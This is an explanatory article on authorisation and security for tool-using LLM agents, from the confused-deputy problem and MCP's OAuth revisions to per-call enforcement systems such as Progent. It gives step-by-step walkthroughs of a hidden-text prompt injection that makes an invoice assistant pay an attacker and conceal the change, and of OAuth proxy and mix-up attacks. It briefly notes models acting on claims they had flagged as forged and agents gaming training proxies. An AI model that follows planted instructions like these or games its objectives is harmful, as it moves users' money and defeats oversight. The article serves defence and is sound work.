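# Securing LLM agents that use tools: authorising each action, isolating tenants, rotating credentials and testing dependencies

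## Before 2025: what a tool call is and whose authority it uses

A large language model (LLM) produces text, and an agent is a program that uses that text to run other software. The model chooses a tool, such as a function that searches a mailbox or sends a payment, reads the result and chooses the next step. An agent that goes wrong can move money, delete files or post private documents, whereas a chatbot would only print a bad sentence. The agent acts using passwords and keys that belong to a person or a company.

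Developers created 177,436 agent tools in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) between November 2024 and February 2026, according to a count cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources. MCP is a common standard by which agents discover and call tools. A growing share of those tools take actions. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists already studied the security problem of programs that act on someone else's behalf, and most defences for agents start from their work.

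### The agent loop

In this example, a software company runs an assistant that handles invoices for two customer firms, North and South. Each firm is a tenant, meaning one of several customers on the same system. The model has four tools: `read_inbox`, `read_invoice`, `send_email` and `pay_invoice(recipient, amount)`. A clerk at North asks it to pay the invoices that arrived this week.

The host program, the ordinary software around the model, sends the model the clerk's request and a description of each tool: its name, a sentence on what it does and a schema, a formal list of the arguments it accepts. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these descriptions go into the system message, the block of standing instructions in the model's input. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured message naming a tool and giving a value for each argument. This message has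 no effect in the outside world until the host acts on it, because the model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The host reads the message, searches the mailbox and sends the model a new request containing the conversation so far and the search result. The model may then call `read_invoice`, and the loop continues until it gives a final answer or stops for another reason, such as a length limit.

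OpenAI brought this arrangement to its models in June 2023. Willison (2023) explained that same day, in *13th June 2023*, an entry on his link blog, that the model returns data describing a function and the developer's code executes it. Microsoft told its customers that they remained in control because execution was up to them. This is true if the host examines the calls, but the simplest host does not. The sample code in OpenAI's guide matches the function's name and runs it with whatever argument the model supplied, which is harmless in this case because the function only fetches a horoscope.

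The schema can require `amount` to be a number and `recipient` to be a string, but it would still accept a thief's account number, which is also a string. The host also cannot check every call before it runs. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the developer's application usually learns of such a call only after it has finished.

### Principals, authentication and authorisation

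When `pay_invoice` runs, it uses the authority of a principal, the entity to which a system grants authorisations and which is therefore the unit of accountability. The term, which security engineers still use, comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder.

Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals behind a tool call in five layers. The first is the user, here the clerk at North, whose request starts the work and limits what should follow from it. The second is the operator, here the software company, which picks the model and the tools, supplies the credentials and sets the rules. The third is the agent, which may pass parts of the job to sub-agents. These form the fourth layer, and they are also driven by models and have their own instructions and memories. The fifth is the tools and the services behind them, such as the mail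 server and the bank. The layers can conflict. A user may ask for something the operator forbids, and an operator may offer a tool that this user has no right to use.

A sub-agent should have less authority than the agent that delegates to it. For example, a sub-agent that summarises invoices does not need to be able to pay them. Surapani and colleagues describe how the reverse happens in practice. The agent gives the sub-agent a partial account of the task, and the sub-agent then calls a service with a credential that identifies the running program rather than the clerk. The bank receives a genuine request but cannot tell what the clerk asked for.

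Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation decides whether that principal may perform a given action on a given object at that moment. An agent commonly authenticates with an access token, a credential (usually under the OAuth standard) that lets its holder call a service within stated limits. One limit is the token's scope, the set of operations it permits. A token with the scope `email.send` lets its holder send email, but does not specify who should receive it, what it may contain or which task requires it.

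*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to summarise the issues of one engineering project but holds a credential that opens many projects. The service accepts a read of any of them, although only one is part of the job. People with the same credential mostly open the record they need, and organisations have long relied on that restraint without writing it down, but an agent can read everything the credential opens. A secret can leak even without an attacker, since a read tool may put it into the model's context and the agent may later include it in an ordinary email.

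A valid credential shows that the service recognises the caller and that the operation is within the token's limits, but not that anyone wanted the action. Narrower tokens help, and extensions to OAuth let a token carry the details of a single transaction, but somebody still has to work out those details. An instruction such as "summarise and send the report" states a goal, and Surapani and colleagues regard translating such goals into permitted operations, objects and recipients as the unsolved part.

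### Complete mediation, least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. They described the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

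Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and it must keep checking during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when designers are tempted to skip the checks. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since. An agent's tool call at noon therefore needs its own check, even if the clerk gave approval at nine o'clock.

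Least privilege means that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage when something goes wrong. An assistant that only answers questions about old invoices should run without `pay_invoice`, so that no mistake or trick can make it pay anyone through that tool. Another of the eight principles, least common mechanism, applies to North and South. Under this principle, designers should minimise the machinery that several users share, because each shared part is a possible path for information between them.

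A system can check every access and still fail. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an example from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a runnable form, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

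The system checked the write and allowed it because the compiler had authority to write to the file, even though the file name came from a customer who did not. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's, with no way to specify which one a given write should use. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it for them.

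The obvious repairs fail because a compiler that refused every file name in SYSX would block people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of forbidden files would need updating whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name an object and grant the right to use it. A customer who wants output in a file gives the compiler the capability for that file, so a customer who has no right to the billing file, and therefore no capability for it, cannot direct output there.

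### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the model follows as an instruction. At first, people did this by typing into chatbots they were using themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described a more dangerous, indirect form, in which an attacker plants the text where someone else's model will read it, such as on a web page, in a code repository or in an email. They found that the chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser would follow instructions on the open page even when the user couldn't see the text. A short planted instruction could make the model fetch a longer one, and a mail assistant that both reads and sends messages could spread an injection from inbox to inbox like a computer worm. They worked with the Bing chatbot of early 2023 and with test applications built around GPT-4. Their observations were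 qualitative, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often a given model follows injected instructions.

When OpenAI released tool calling, it warned that untrusted data in a tool's output can instruct the model to take unintended actions. *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the warning.

The weakness comes from the loop itself. Tool descriptions, the clerk's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one stretch of text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed this in December 2025, because many people were comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can stop that attack by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a model has no such separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent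 warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC as saying that there is only ever the next token (the next fragment of text to predict), and that prompt injection may therefore never be totally mitigated. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends that developers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

An agent has the same problem as Hardy's compiler, in a worse form. The compiler accepted a file name from the customer in one known place, and it wrote statistics and debugging output in separate parts of its code, so a programmer could have labelled each write with the authority behind it. An agent accepts text from anyone who can send it an email. Any of that text may influence any later tool call, and the model keeps no reliable record of which sentence led to which call. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the system to track, for each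 call, who passed authority to whom and where the content behind the call came from. The clerk may have authority to pay suppliers, but that authority should not automatically cover a payment to an account number taken from an email.

Developers try to make models resist planted instructions. The NCSC lists detectors for injected text, training that favours instructions over anything in the data, and markers that show the model which part is data. These can make an attack less likely to succeed. But Millstone and colleagues object that a prompt telling the model to ignore planted instructions relies on the same fallible model to read the hostile text and police itself. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a tool call is a proposal. An enforcement point outside the model has to decide whether to allow, change, hold or refuse it.

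### An attack on the invoice assistant

Suppose the software company has installed no such safeguard, and the host runs every well-formed call. An attacker has taken over the mailbox of one of North's real suppliers.

1. The supplier's email reaches North's inbox with a genuine invoice for £4,200. Below it, in white letters on a white background, a line says that the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number and adds that the payment confirmation should not mention the change.
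2. The clerk asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices. The model calls `read_inbox`, the host runs the call with North's mail credential, and the hidden line enters the model's context along with everything else.
3. The model calls `read_invoice` and receives the supplier's name, the sum and the old account number. Its context now holds two account numbers and an instruction in favour of the second.
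4. The model follows the instruction and calls `pay_invoice` with the attacker's account and 4,200.
5. The host confirms that the arguments have the right form and sends the payment order with North's token. The bank recognises the token, finds payments within its scope and transfers the money.
6. The result returns to the model, which tells the clerk that it has paid the week's invoices.

The bank authenticated a genuine customer, the token was valid, and the sum matched a real invoice, so a ceiling on payments would not have stopped this one. The clerk had authorised a payment to this supplier, but nobody at North had authorised paying it into this account.

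Part of the trouble is that the tool lets the model choose the recipient. OpenAI's guide advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has, and gives the example of a refund function that takes no order number. The advice is meant to reduce the model's work, but it would also have helped here. If `pay_invoice` had taken the account from North's own supplier records, the hidden line would have had no argument to change. That is close to Hardy's capability, since the clerk's request would then identify the payee and the right to pay them together. This design would not help with a supplier North has never paid before, and `send_email` would still need a recipient.

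Researchers test agents on almost exactly this case. *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 70 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker's goals, includes a simulated bank in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill from a text file and the attacker tries to have as much money as possible sent to another account. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) still uses the benchmark, and explains that it determines whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the state of the simulated world afterwards, such as whether the email was sent or the money moved. This is the right measure for an agent with a payment tool, because a polite or suspicious reply from the model doesn't undo a transfer.

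Checking every tool call before it runs is meant to stop the assistant from using North's authority for a payment nobody at North wanted. Separating tenants is meant to stop a request or a planted instruction on North's side from reaching South's mail, invoices or money. Limiting credentials and replacing them promptly is meant to stop a thief who copies North's payment token from doing much with it or using it for long. Testing third-party code and tools is meant to stop a malicious component inside the assistant from stealing secrets or sending payments on its own, without a call from the model that could be checked.

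## November 2024 to July 2026: how an agent proves who it is

Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 without a login system. In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the agent's host program that connects to it. The *Overview* (2024) in MCP's launch specification kept authentication and authorisation out of the core protocol and left clients and servers to negotiate their own arrangements. A server on the user's computer could read a key from an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. MCP still recommends this for local servers.

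Authorisation is harder on a remote server because many people use it. The server must identify whose authority is behind each request, and users need a way to give an assistant some access without handing over a password. Websites already used OAuth for this. OAuth has four roles. In the invoice example, the clerk at North is the resource owner, the person whose access the assistant will use. The assistant's host program is the client. An authorisation server checks the clerk's identity, asks for consent and issues an access token. The tool server, called the resource server in OAuth, accepts the token and carries out the request.

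### Four revisions of the rules

In March 2025, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added "a comprehensive authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1", which the changelog lists as that version's first major change. Authorisation remained optional, and still is. In the specification's worked example, one program both offered the tools and issued the tokens. If the user's account was with another company, the MCP server could send the user there to log in, keep the token that came back and issue a second token of its own. A developer who wanted to publish one small tool could therefore end up running a login service and storing other people's credentials.

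The March rules also did not require a token to specify which server it was for. Suppose North's assistant connects to an accounting server and a free currency converter, and both accept tokens from the same login service. If the accounting server doesn't check which server a token was issued for, the converter's operator can use the token it receives from the assistant to read North's accounts.

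The June 2025 revision addressed both problems. It classed MCP servers as resource servers, so that a separate authorisation server could issue the tokens, and it gave clients a standard way to find that server. It also required clients to name the intended tool server whenever they request a token. According to the Model Context Protocol's June 2025 changelog, this rule is meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens.

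The same revision added a page of security advice, and the Model Context Protocol's current version of that page describes a confused-deputy attack on proxies. A proxy in this sense is an MCP server that passes work on to another company's service, such as a bank, and uses a single client ID there for all its customers. The attack goes like this:

1. The clerk connects the assistant through the proxy and approves access on the bank's login page. The bank stores a cookie in the clerk's browser so that it need not ask again about this client ID.
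2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, gives an address under the attacker's control as the place to send authorisation codes, and emails the clerk a link.
3. The clerk clicks. The bank recognises the proxy's ID and the cookie, and skips the consent page.
4. The proxy sends a code to the attacker's address. The attacker trades it for a token and can now reach the bank's service as the clerk.

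Like the operating system in Hardy's story, the bank can check that an ID has permission but cannot tell who is using it. A proxy must therefore get the user's consent separately for each newly registered client, on a page that shows the client's name, the scopes it requests and the address that will receive the code.

A client needs an ID at every authorisation server it uses, but an assistant may need to connect to a server that nobody arranged for in advance. The March rules had recommended Dynamic Client Registration, in which the client sends its details to the authorisation server and receives an ID. Dissanayaka (2026) objects in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that the authorisation server then has to keep a record of every short-lived client that ever connects. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol instead recommended Client ID Metadata Documents, in which the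 client's ID is a web address where the authorisation server can download a description of the client. The revision's changelog also lists incremental consent, which lets a client ask for more access partway through a job.

A metadata document identifies a client but doesn't show that the client is honest. Nor does it prevent a program on the user's own computer from impersonating a well-known desktop assistant, because both receive their authorisation codes at the same local address. The authorisation server has to show the user that address and should add a warning.

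The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol was still current in late 2026, according to the protocol's blog. Most of its major changes, listed in the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), concern how clients and servers exchange messages. The revision removed sessions, so a server that needs to keep information between calls now gives the client an identifier, such as a shopping-cart number. Servers must not treat that identifier as proof of who is calling. The changes to authorisation are smaller, and two of them protect clients that use several authorisation servers. A client must store its credentials under the name of the authorisation server that issued them and must never present them to a different one. When a login response includes the name of the authorisation server that sent it, the client must check that name. The revision also deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, though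 it remains available for older systems.

### One login, step by step

Under the July 2026 rules, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the assistant's first contact with North's accounting server runs as follows.

1. The client sends the accounting server a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a metadata document, along with the scope the request needs, here `invoices:read`.
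2. The client downloads the document, which lists the authorisation servers that the accounting server trusts. It picks one and downloads that server's own metadata, which contains its official name (the issuer), its login page and the address at which it issues tokens. The client records the issuer.
3. The client generates a random secret and computes a hash of it, a fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the secret. It opens the clerk's browser at the login page and passes along the hash, its client ID, the scope and the accounting server's address.
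4. The clerk signs in and agrees to the access. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with an authorisation code and, if it supports this, its issuer name. The client compares the name with the one it recorded.
5. The client sends the authorisation server the code, the original secret and the accounting server's address. The authorisation server checks that the secret matches the hash and returns an access token. A thief who intercepts only the code can't use it, because the thief doesn't have the secret.
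6. The client repeats its first request with the token attached. The accounting server checks that the token is genuine and has not expired, that its scope covers the request, and that its audience, the service it is for, is this server. It then returns the invoices. Every later request carries the token and goes through the same checks.

The client has to name the accounting server in steps 3 and 5 so that the authorisation server can write the audience into the token. Dissanayaka considers failure to check the audience the most common exploit in production. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the binding works only when the authorisation server supports the field that names the tool server, and it may not. The tool server must still reject any token that it can't confirm was meant for it. If it skips this check, it can accept tokens meant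 for other servers.

Discovery adds a risk because the client fetches URLs supplied by an unknown server. A malicious server could supply a URL inside the client's own network, such as the address of the internal service that gives a cloud machine its credentials. The security page advises clients that run on servers to block private network addresses, check redirects, and send these requests through a proxy that refuses internal destinations. An authorisation server that downloads client metadata documents needs the same protections.

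### Why a server must not pass a token on

If the accounting server needs to call the bank, MCP forbids it from forwarding the token it received from the assistant, although that would be the simplest approach to code. The server must obtain a separate token for the bank from an authorisation server that the bank trusts.

The forwarded token was meant for another service. If the bank accepted it, anyone who stole it from the accounting server, or from any other service that had handled it, could use it at the bank directly. The bank's logs might also show the wrong caller, which would mislead anyone investigating a theft. And a client could bypass the accounting server's limits, such as a maximum number of requests per minute, by sending its token straight to the bank.

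With separate tokens, a thief who copies the assistant's token for the accounting server can reach only that server. Until the token expires, the thief can still do anything there that its scope allows, which may include making payments.

### What incremental consent adds

The clerk first asked to see invoices, so the token permits only reading. When the assistant later calls `pay_invoice`, the accounting server rejects the call with an error stating that the scope is insufficient and that `invoices:pay` is required. The client sends the clerk back to the authorisation server to approve the new scope, then retries the call. The client therefore requests permission to pay only when the assistant needs it.

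Servers should request all the scopes an operation needs at once, so that the user doesn't have to approve them one at a time. Under the July revision, clients should also request their existing scopes along with any new one. A server may name only the new scope when it refuses a request, and a client that then requested only that scope could lose access it already had, such as the ability to read invoices. Requesting the scopes together keeps long jobs running, but the token tends to accumulate scopes during a job, including some the assistant no longer needs.

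Dissanayaka, who designs identity systems for agents at the software company WSO2, calls this step "human-clicked OAuth stretched over an autonomous caller". The person consents when OAuth grants access, but the agent may use that access hundreds of calls later in ways the person never pictured. The extra request gives the clerk a second chance to object. But the consent page shows a request to pay invoices, which is what the clerk asked the assistant to do, so the clerk will probably approve even if a planted instruction has already changed the account number.

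### The mix-up attack

A mix-up attack makes a client send a dishonest authorisation server a code that an honest one issued. Suppose the assistant already uses North's accounting server, and the clerk connects the assistant to a new tool whose authorisation server belongs to an attacker.

1. The client opens the clerk's browser at the attacker's login page and sends along the hash of its secret.
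2. The attacker's page immediately redirects the browser to the honest authorisation server, asking for access to the accounting server under the assistant's client ID and with the same hash.
3. The clerk sees a familiar login page and a familiar program, and agrees.
4. The honest server sends a valid code back to the client.
5. The client believes it is dealing with the attacker's server, so it sends the code there, together with the secret.
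6. The attacker presents both to the honest server and receives a token for North's accounts.

Checking the issuer stops this attack. The client recorded the attacker's server as the issuer it expected, but the response carries the honest server's name, so the client discards the code before sending it anywhere. The secret from step 3 of the login doesn't help here, because the client itself sends it to the attacker.

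The proposal behind this rule, *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026), considers the main alternative of giving the client a different return address for each authorisation server. That can't work with client metadata documents, because a fixed document can't list a return address for every authorisation server the client might connect to.

The new check, which Dissanayaka says "slams the door" on the attack, works only if the authorisation server sends its name. The July revision recommends this but doesn't require it. If an honest server sends no name and has never announced that it would, the client carries on and the attack still works. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a future revision.

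### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

In the login above, the clerk decides whether the assistant may use the accounting server. A company with 500 employees and 20 tool servers could face 10,000 such decisions, and its IT department would have to cancel a departing employee's access at each server. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to the Model Context Protocol, moves these decisions to the company's identity provider, the service through which employees already sign in to their work accounts. According to *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026), the extension became stable on 18 June 2026, and Anthropic, Microsoft and the identity provider Okta are adopting it.

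North's administrator sets a policy once, for example that everyone in the accounts department may reach the accounting server through the assistant. The client then obtains a token without showing the clerk a consent page:

1. The clerk signs in to the assistant through North's identity provider.
2. The client asks the identity provider for permission to reach the accounting server. The identity provider checks the policy and signs an identity assertion, a short statement that names the clerk, the client and the authorisation server that should accept it.
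3. The client sends the assertion to the accounting server's authorisation server.
4. The authorisation server validates the assertion, finds the clerk's account and returns an ordinary access token.
5. The client calls the accounting server with that token, as in any other login.

Most of the security depends on step 4. Anthropic, whose Claude assistant supports the scheme, gives developers nine checks to run in order. The first is that the assertion comes from the one issuer this customer has registered. The authorisation server has to compare the issuer's whole address. In one variant, still in beta, Claude signs the assertions itself under a separate address for each customer, and those addresses differ only in their last part. A server that compared only the domain would let any of those customers' users into North's workspace.

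The authorisation server next verifies the signature using keys that the issuer publishes. It ignores any key inside the assertion, since a forger could have supplied it. It then confirms that the assertion is of the right type, is addressed to this server, names both a user and the client presenting it, and hasn't expired. Finally, it checks that nobody has presented the same assertion before, so a thief can't reuse one copied after its first use.

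Looking up a user's account by email is also risky, because anyone who runs an identity provider can put any email address in an assertion. The service should therefore accept only addresses that it has verified itself or that are on a domain the customer has shown it owns.

The client renews its access in the background, so a tool server can issue tokens that last an hour without interrupting users. When an administrator removes an employee, the identity provider stops issuing new assertions for them, but any token already issued works until it expires. The tool server also keeps its own access rules. Atlassian, which is testing the scheme for its own MCP server, validates the assertion and then issues its own tokens with its own scopes.

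This improves a company's control over which services its employees' agents can reach, and gives it one list to update when somebody leaves. But the clerk no longer sees what the assistant is asking for. The policy allows accounts staff to use the accounting server, and it applies equally to a careful request and to a call caused by a planted instruction.

### Delegation from one service to the next

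Under the ban on passing tokens along, the accounting server gets its own token for the bank, so the bank may no longer know that the clerk is behind the payment. MCP allows the accounting server to act as an OAuth client of the bank, but its core authorisation rules don't say how to pass the clerk's identity to the bank.

Under an older internet standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), the accounting server sends an authorisation server the token it received from the assistant, with proof of its own identity, and requests a new token for the bank. (MCP Directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* (2026) points out that Enterprise-Managed Authorization uses the same standard to obtain the identity assertion.) The new token can use impersonation or delegation. An impersonation token names only the clerk, so the bank cannot distinguish the clerk from the software.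 A delegation token names the clerk as the subject and, in a separate field, the accounting server as the actor. The bank can then let the clerk pay up to £10,000 in person but only £1,000 through software, and its logs show both parties.

Delegation is the better choice for agents, since the program may do things the person doesn't want. The actor field can also hold earlier actors, so a token might record that the clerk's authority went through the assistant, then a sub-agent, then the accounting server. But under the standard, services are to base their decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. An auditor can later see that an unreliable sub-agent was in the chain, but a bank that follows the standard can't refuse the payment for that reason.

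Each exchange can also narrow the token's scope. If the clerk's token covers reading and paying, the assistant can request a read-only token for a sub-agent that summarises invoices. Whatever text that sub-agent has read, it can't pay anyone with this token, because the accounting server will reject the payment. Delegation also branches and merges when several agents work together, as Surapani and colleagues note, so one job may involve many exchanges. The token exchange standard lets a client request a narrower scope but leaves the policy to the authorisation server, so narrowing happens only if a developer requests it or an administrator enforces it. Narrowing also requires an extra request each time, which gives a busy developer a reason to hand every sub-agent the same token.

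### Agents with no user present

An agent that matches payments to invoices overnight runs when no clerk is there to log in. The March 2025 rules already covered this case with an OAuth flow called client credentials, in which a program obtains a token in its own name. The program must first prove its identity to the authorisation server. Developers often use a long-lasting password for this, which somebody must store, protect and replace.

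SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard that lets a program prove its identity without such a password. An operator first records how to recognise the program, for example that the invoice agent runs from a particular software image under a particular system account. When the agent starts, it requests credentials from an identity service on the same machine. The service identifies the calling process through the operating system or the software that manages the machines, rather than from anything the agent supplies, and checks it against the operator's record. If they match, the service issues a short-lived signed certificate or token carrying the agent's name, and renews it while the agent runs. The agent can then present it to an authorisation server or directly to another service.

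This identifies the running software, but not the user or the job. The copy of the agent that works for North gets the same name as the copy that works for South unless the operator registers them separately. An agent that has read a planted instruction still gets its certificate, because it runs from the right image under the right account.

### Whether existing standards are enough

In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) argues that agents don't need a new kind of identity system. None of the July changes to authorisation introduced a new concept. Companies have long had programs that act for absent users, run for days and ask for more access as they go, and already have the staff and software to manage them. On this view, companies need to apply known methods consistently across more systems.

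MCP's history supports much of this. The standard for naming a token's audience dates from 2020 and the one for checking the issuer from 2022, so both fixes existed before MCP launched. Its maintainers repaired each flaw by adopting an existing rule. Inventing a new one would have taken longer and probably introduced other flaws. In a proposal that also adopts an existing rule, Lauber explicitly rejects a check designed specifically for MCP.

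The opposing case concerns what happens after login. A user who approves an ordinary application has a fair idea of what it will do with the access, because it does what its programmers wrote. An agent chooses its actions as it reads, and some of what it reads comes from strangers. Surapani and colleagues accept that the underlying ideas are old, but argue that existing mechanisms don't cover the combination of several principals, tools discovered during the job, loosely worded goals and untrusted text that shapes the next step. Dissanayaka admires the July rules but similarly concludes that OAuth can establish only that the grant is valid, and that software around the agent must check whether the user still wants a particular action.

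Tabata's argument is convincing for the questions OAuth was built to answer, namely who is calling which service and on whose behalf. A company inventing its own replacement would probably repeat mistakes that OAuth's designers have already corrected. The argument doesn't cover whether a particular payment belongs to the clerk's task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also has a project on agent identity.

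### What a token leaves out

Suppose North's software company has adopted everything above. The accounting server accepts only tokens meant for it, the client has checked the issuer, and North's identity provider has approved the connection. The token names both the clerk and the assistant. Its scope is `invoices:pay`, the narrowest the accounting server offers for this work.

The hidden line in the supplier's email could still make the assistant send £4,200 to the attacker, because every one of these checks would succeed. The token authorises this assistant to pay invoices for this clerk, but it doesn't specify invoice 1187, the supplier's usual account or the clerk's request to pay what arrived this week. Adding a payee to the token would not help if the model supplied the payee after reading the email, since the token would then authorise payment to the attacker's account.

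## 2025: the first systems that check every tool call

Surapani and colleagues argue that approving an agent once, before it starts work, is weaker than ordinary OAuth consent because nobody knows yet which calls it will make. A call that was right as the first step of a job may also be wrong as the fiftieth, even if the agent's access token is valid for hours more.

Developers could hide the tools an agent didn't need, but each remaining tool kept its full permissions. They could log every call, but logging doesn't reverse a payment. Some managed platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock Agents, pass every call through the cloud provider's permission system, which checks whether the agent's role may use a particular function. That system has no record of what the clerk asked for, so it can't check whether a payment matches the request.

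Three research systems from 2025, Progent, CaMeL and FIDES, decide separately whether to allow each tool call. Progent examines the call's arguments. CaMeL and FIDES also track where the data behind the call came from.

### Why a system prompt is not an enforcement point

The easiest place to put a rule, such as "never pay an account that is missing from the supplier records", is the system prompt. The model will usually follow it, but if a planted instruction leads the model to break the rule, nothing blocks the call. In its guidance page *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) considers prompt instructions insufficient as the only form of authorisation, because an attacker can manipulate them with clever wording.

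Surapani and colleagues add that nobody can verify a model's compliance on every possible input, and that a prompt leaves no record of a decision for an auditor to inspect. They also argue that the component being trained is a poor place for the security boundary, because training rewards a measurable proxy for what the designers wanted, and agents sometimes learn to satisfy the proxy while defeating its purpose.

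*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a test of a proxy that controls which MCP tools an agent can discover. When only a prompt restricted the agent, 48.5% to 68.5% of invocations were unauthorised. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt reduced this to between 4% and 37%, and filtering the tools outside the model reduced it to zero. The zero is expected because the agent never received the forbidden tools. This kind of filter doesn't check the arguments the agent passes to the remaining tools.

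Detecting something suspicious does not reliably stop a model from acting on it. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), some models labelled a claim in their input as forged and then acted on it anyway. Both happened within a single response in 25 of 509 logged executions. Other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not act on the claim once they had detected the forgery.

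Coding agents often read their standing instructions from a rule file in the project. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study in which the software around the model had no control enforcing 84% to 96% of the security rules in such files.

Training makes models propose fewer bad calls. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes training Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to follow its system prompt more closely. On the easiest AgentDojo tasks, attacks succeeded 4.24% of the time before this training and 0.91% after it. A further round of training on preferred answers reduced the figure to zero. The original model completed only a quarter of the users' tasks under attack, so some attacks may have failed because the model couldn't carry them out.

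Surapani and colleagues accept that such training is valuable as a first filter, but they object that an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred emails will succeed. A company can tolerate that rate for bad summaries, but not for bank transfers.

### Progent: rules about tool names and arguments

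Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, placed a rule checker between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum, a list of permitted values or a text pattern. It can also specify what happens to a blocked call. Progent can stop the agent, ask the user or, by default, return an error message to the model. The checker handles each call as follows:

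1. It collects the rules for the tool in question and puts those that forbid ahead of those that allow.
2. It inserts the call's actual arguments into the conditions and obeys the first rule whose conditions hold.
3. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

No language model takes part in these steps, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same answer.

A language model writes the rules, because nobody could write a separate policy by hand for every request. It produces the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. The agent then receives information that should change the policy, so after each tool call a model decides, without seeing the tool's result, whether an update might be needed. If so, a model reads the result and proposes new rules.

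A planted instruction could influence that proposal, so Progent compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. The solver looks for a counterexample, a call that P′ would allow and P would block. If it finds one, the update is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

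This guarantee is only as strong as the first policy. For example, the first policy for the invoice assistant might let `pay_invoice` send money to any account, because the clerk's request names no suppliers. The hidden line in the email could then lead the updating model to allow payments only to the attacker's account. The solver would correctly classify this as a narrowing, and Progent would apply it without asking for approval. If the first policy permits only reading, the same update counts as an expansion and needs approval. The legitimate update, which allows payment to the real supplier, also needs approval, so the approver has to tell the two apart.

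Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. AgentDojo's attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The benchmark also measures task completion with and without attacks, and counts a task completed under attack only if the attack caused no side effects. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, running the agent and writing the policies, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, which has ten scenarios and five attack templates, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues plot task completion in charts and describe it as maintained on both benchmarks.

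These tests imitated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically, so the low attack rates show that the model wrote good policies, not that the solver's check stopped attacks. Keeping the first policy fixed throughout the job had already reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. It fell to zero when a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few updates to check.

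The results also support using trained models and external checks together. AgentDojo attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 without Progent and 0.5% of the time with it. Attacks aimed at the updating step, such as a planted request to allow all tools, raised the success rate only slightly.

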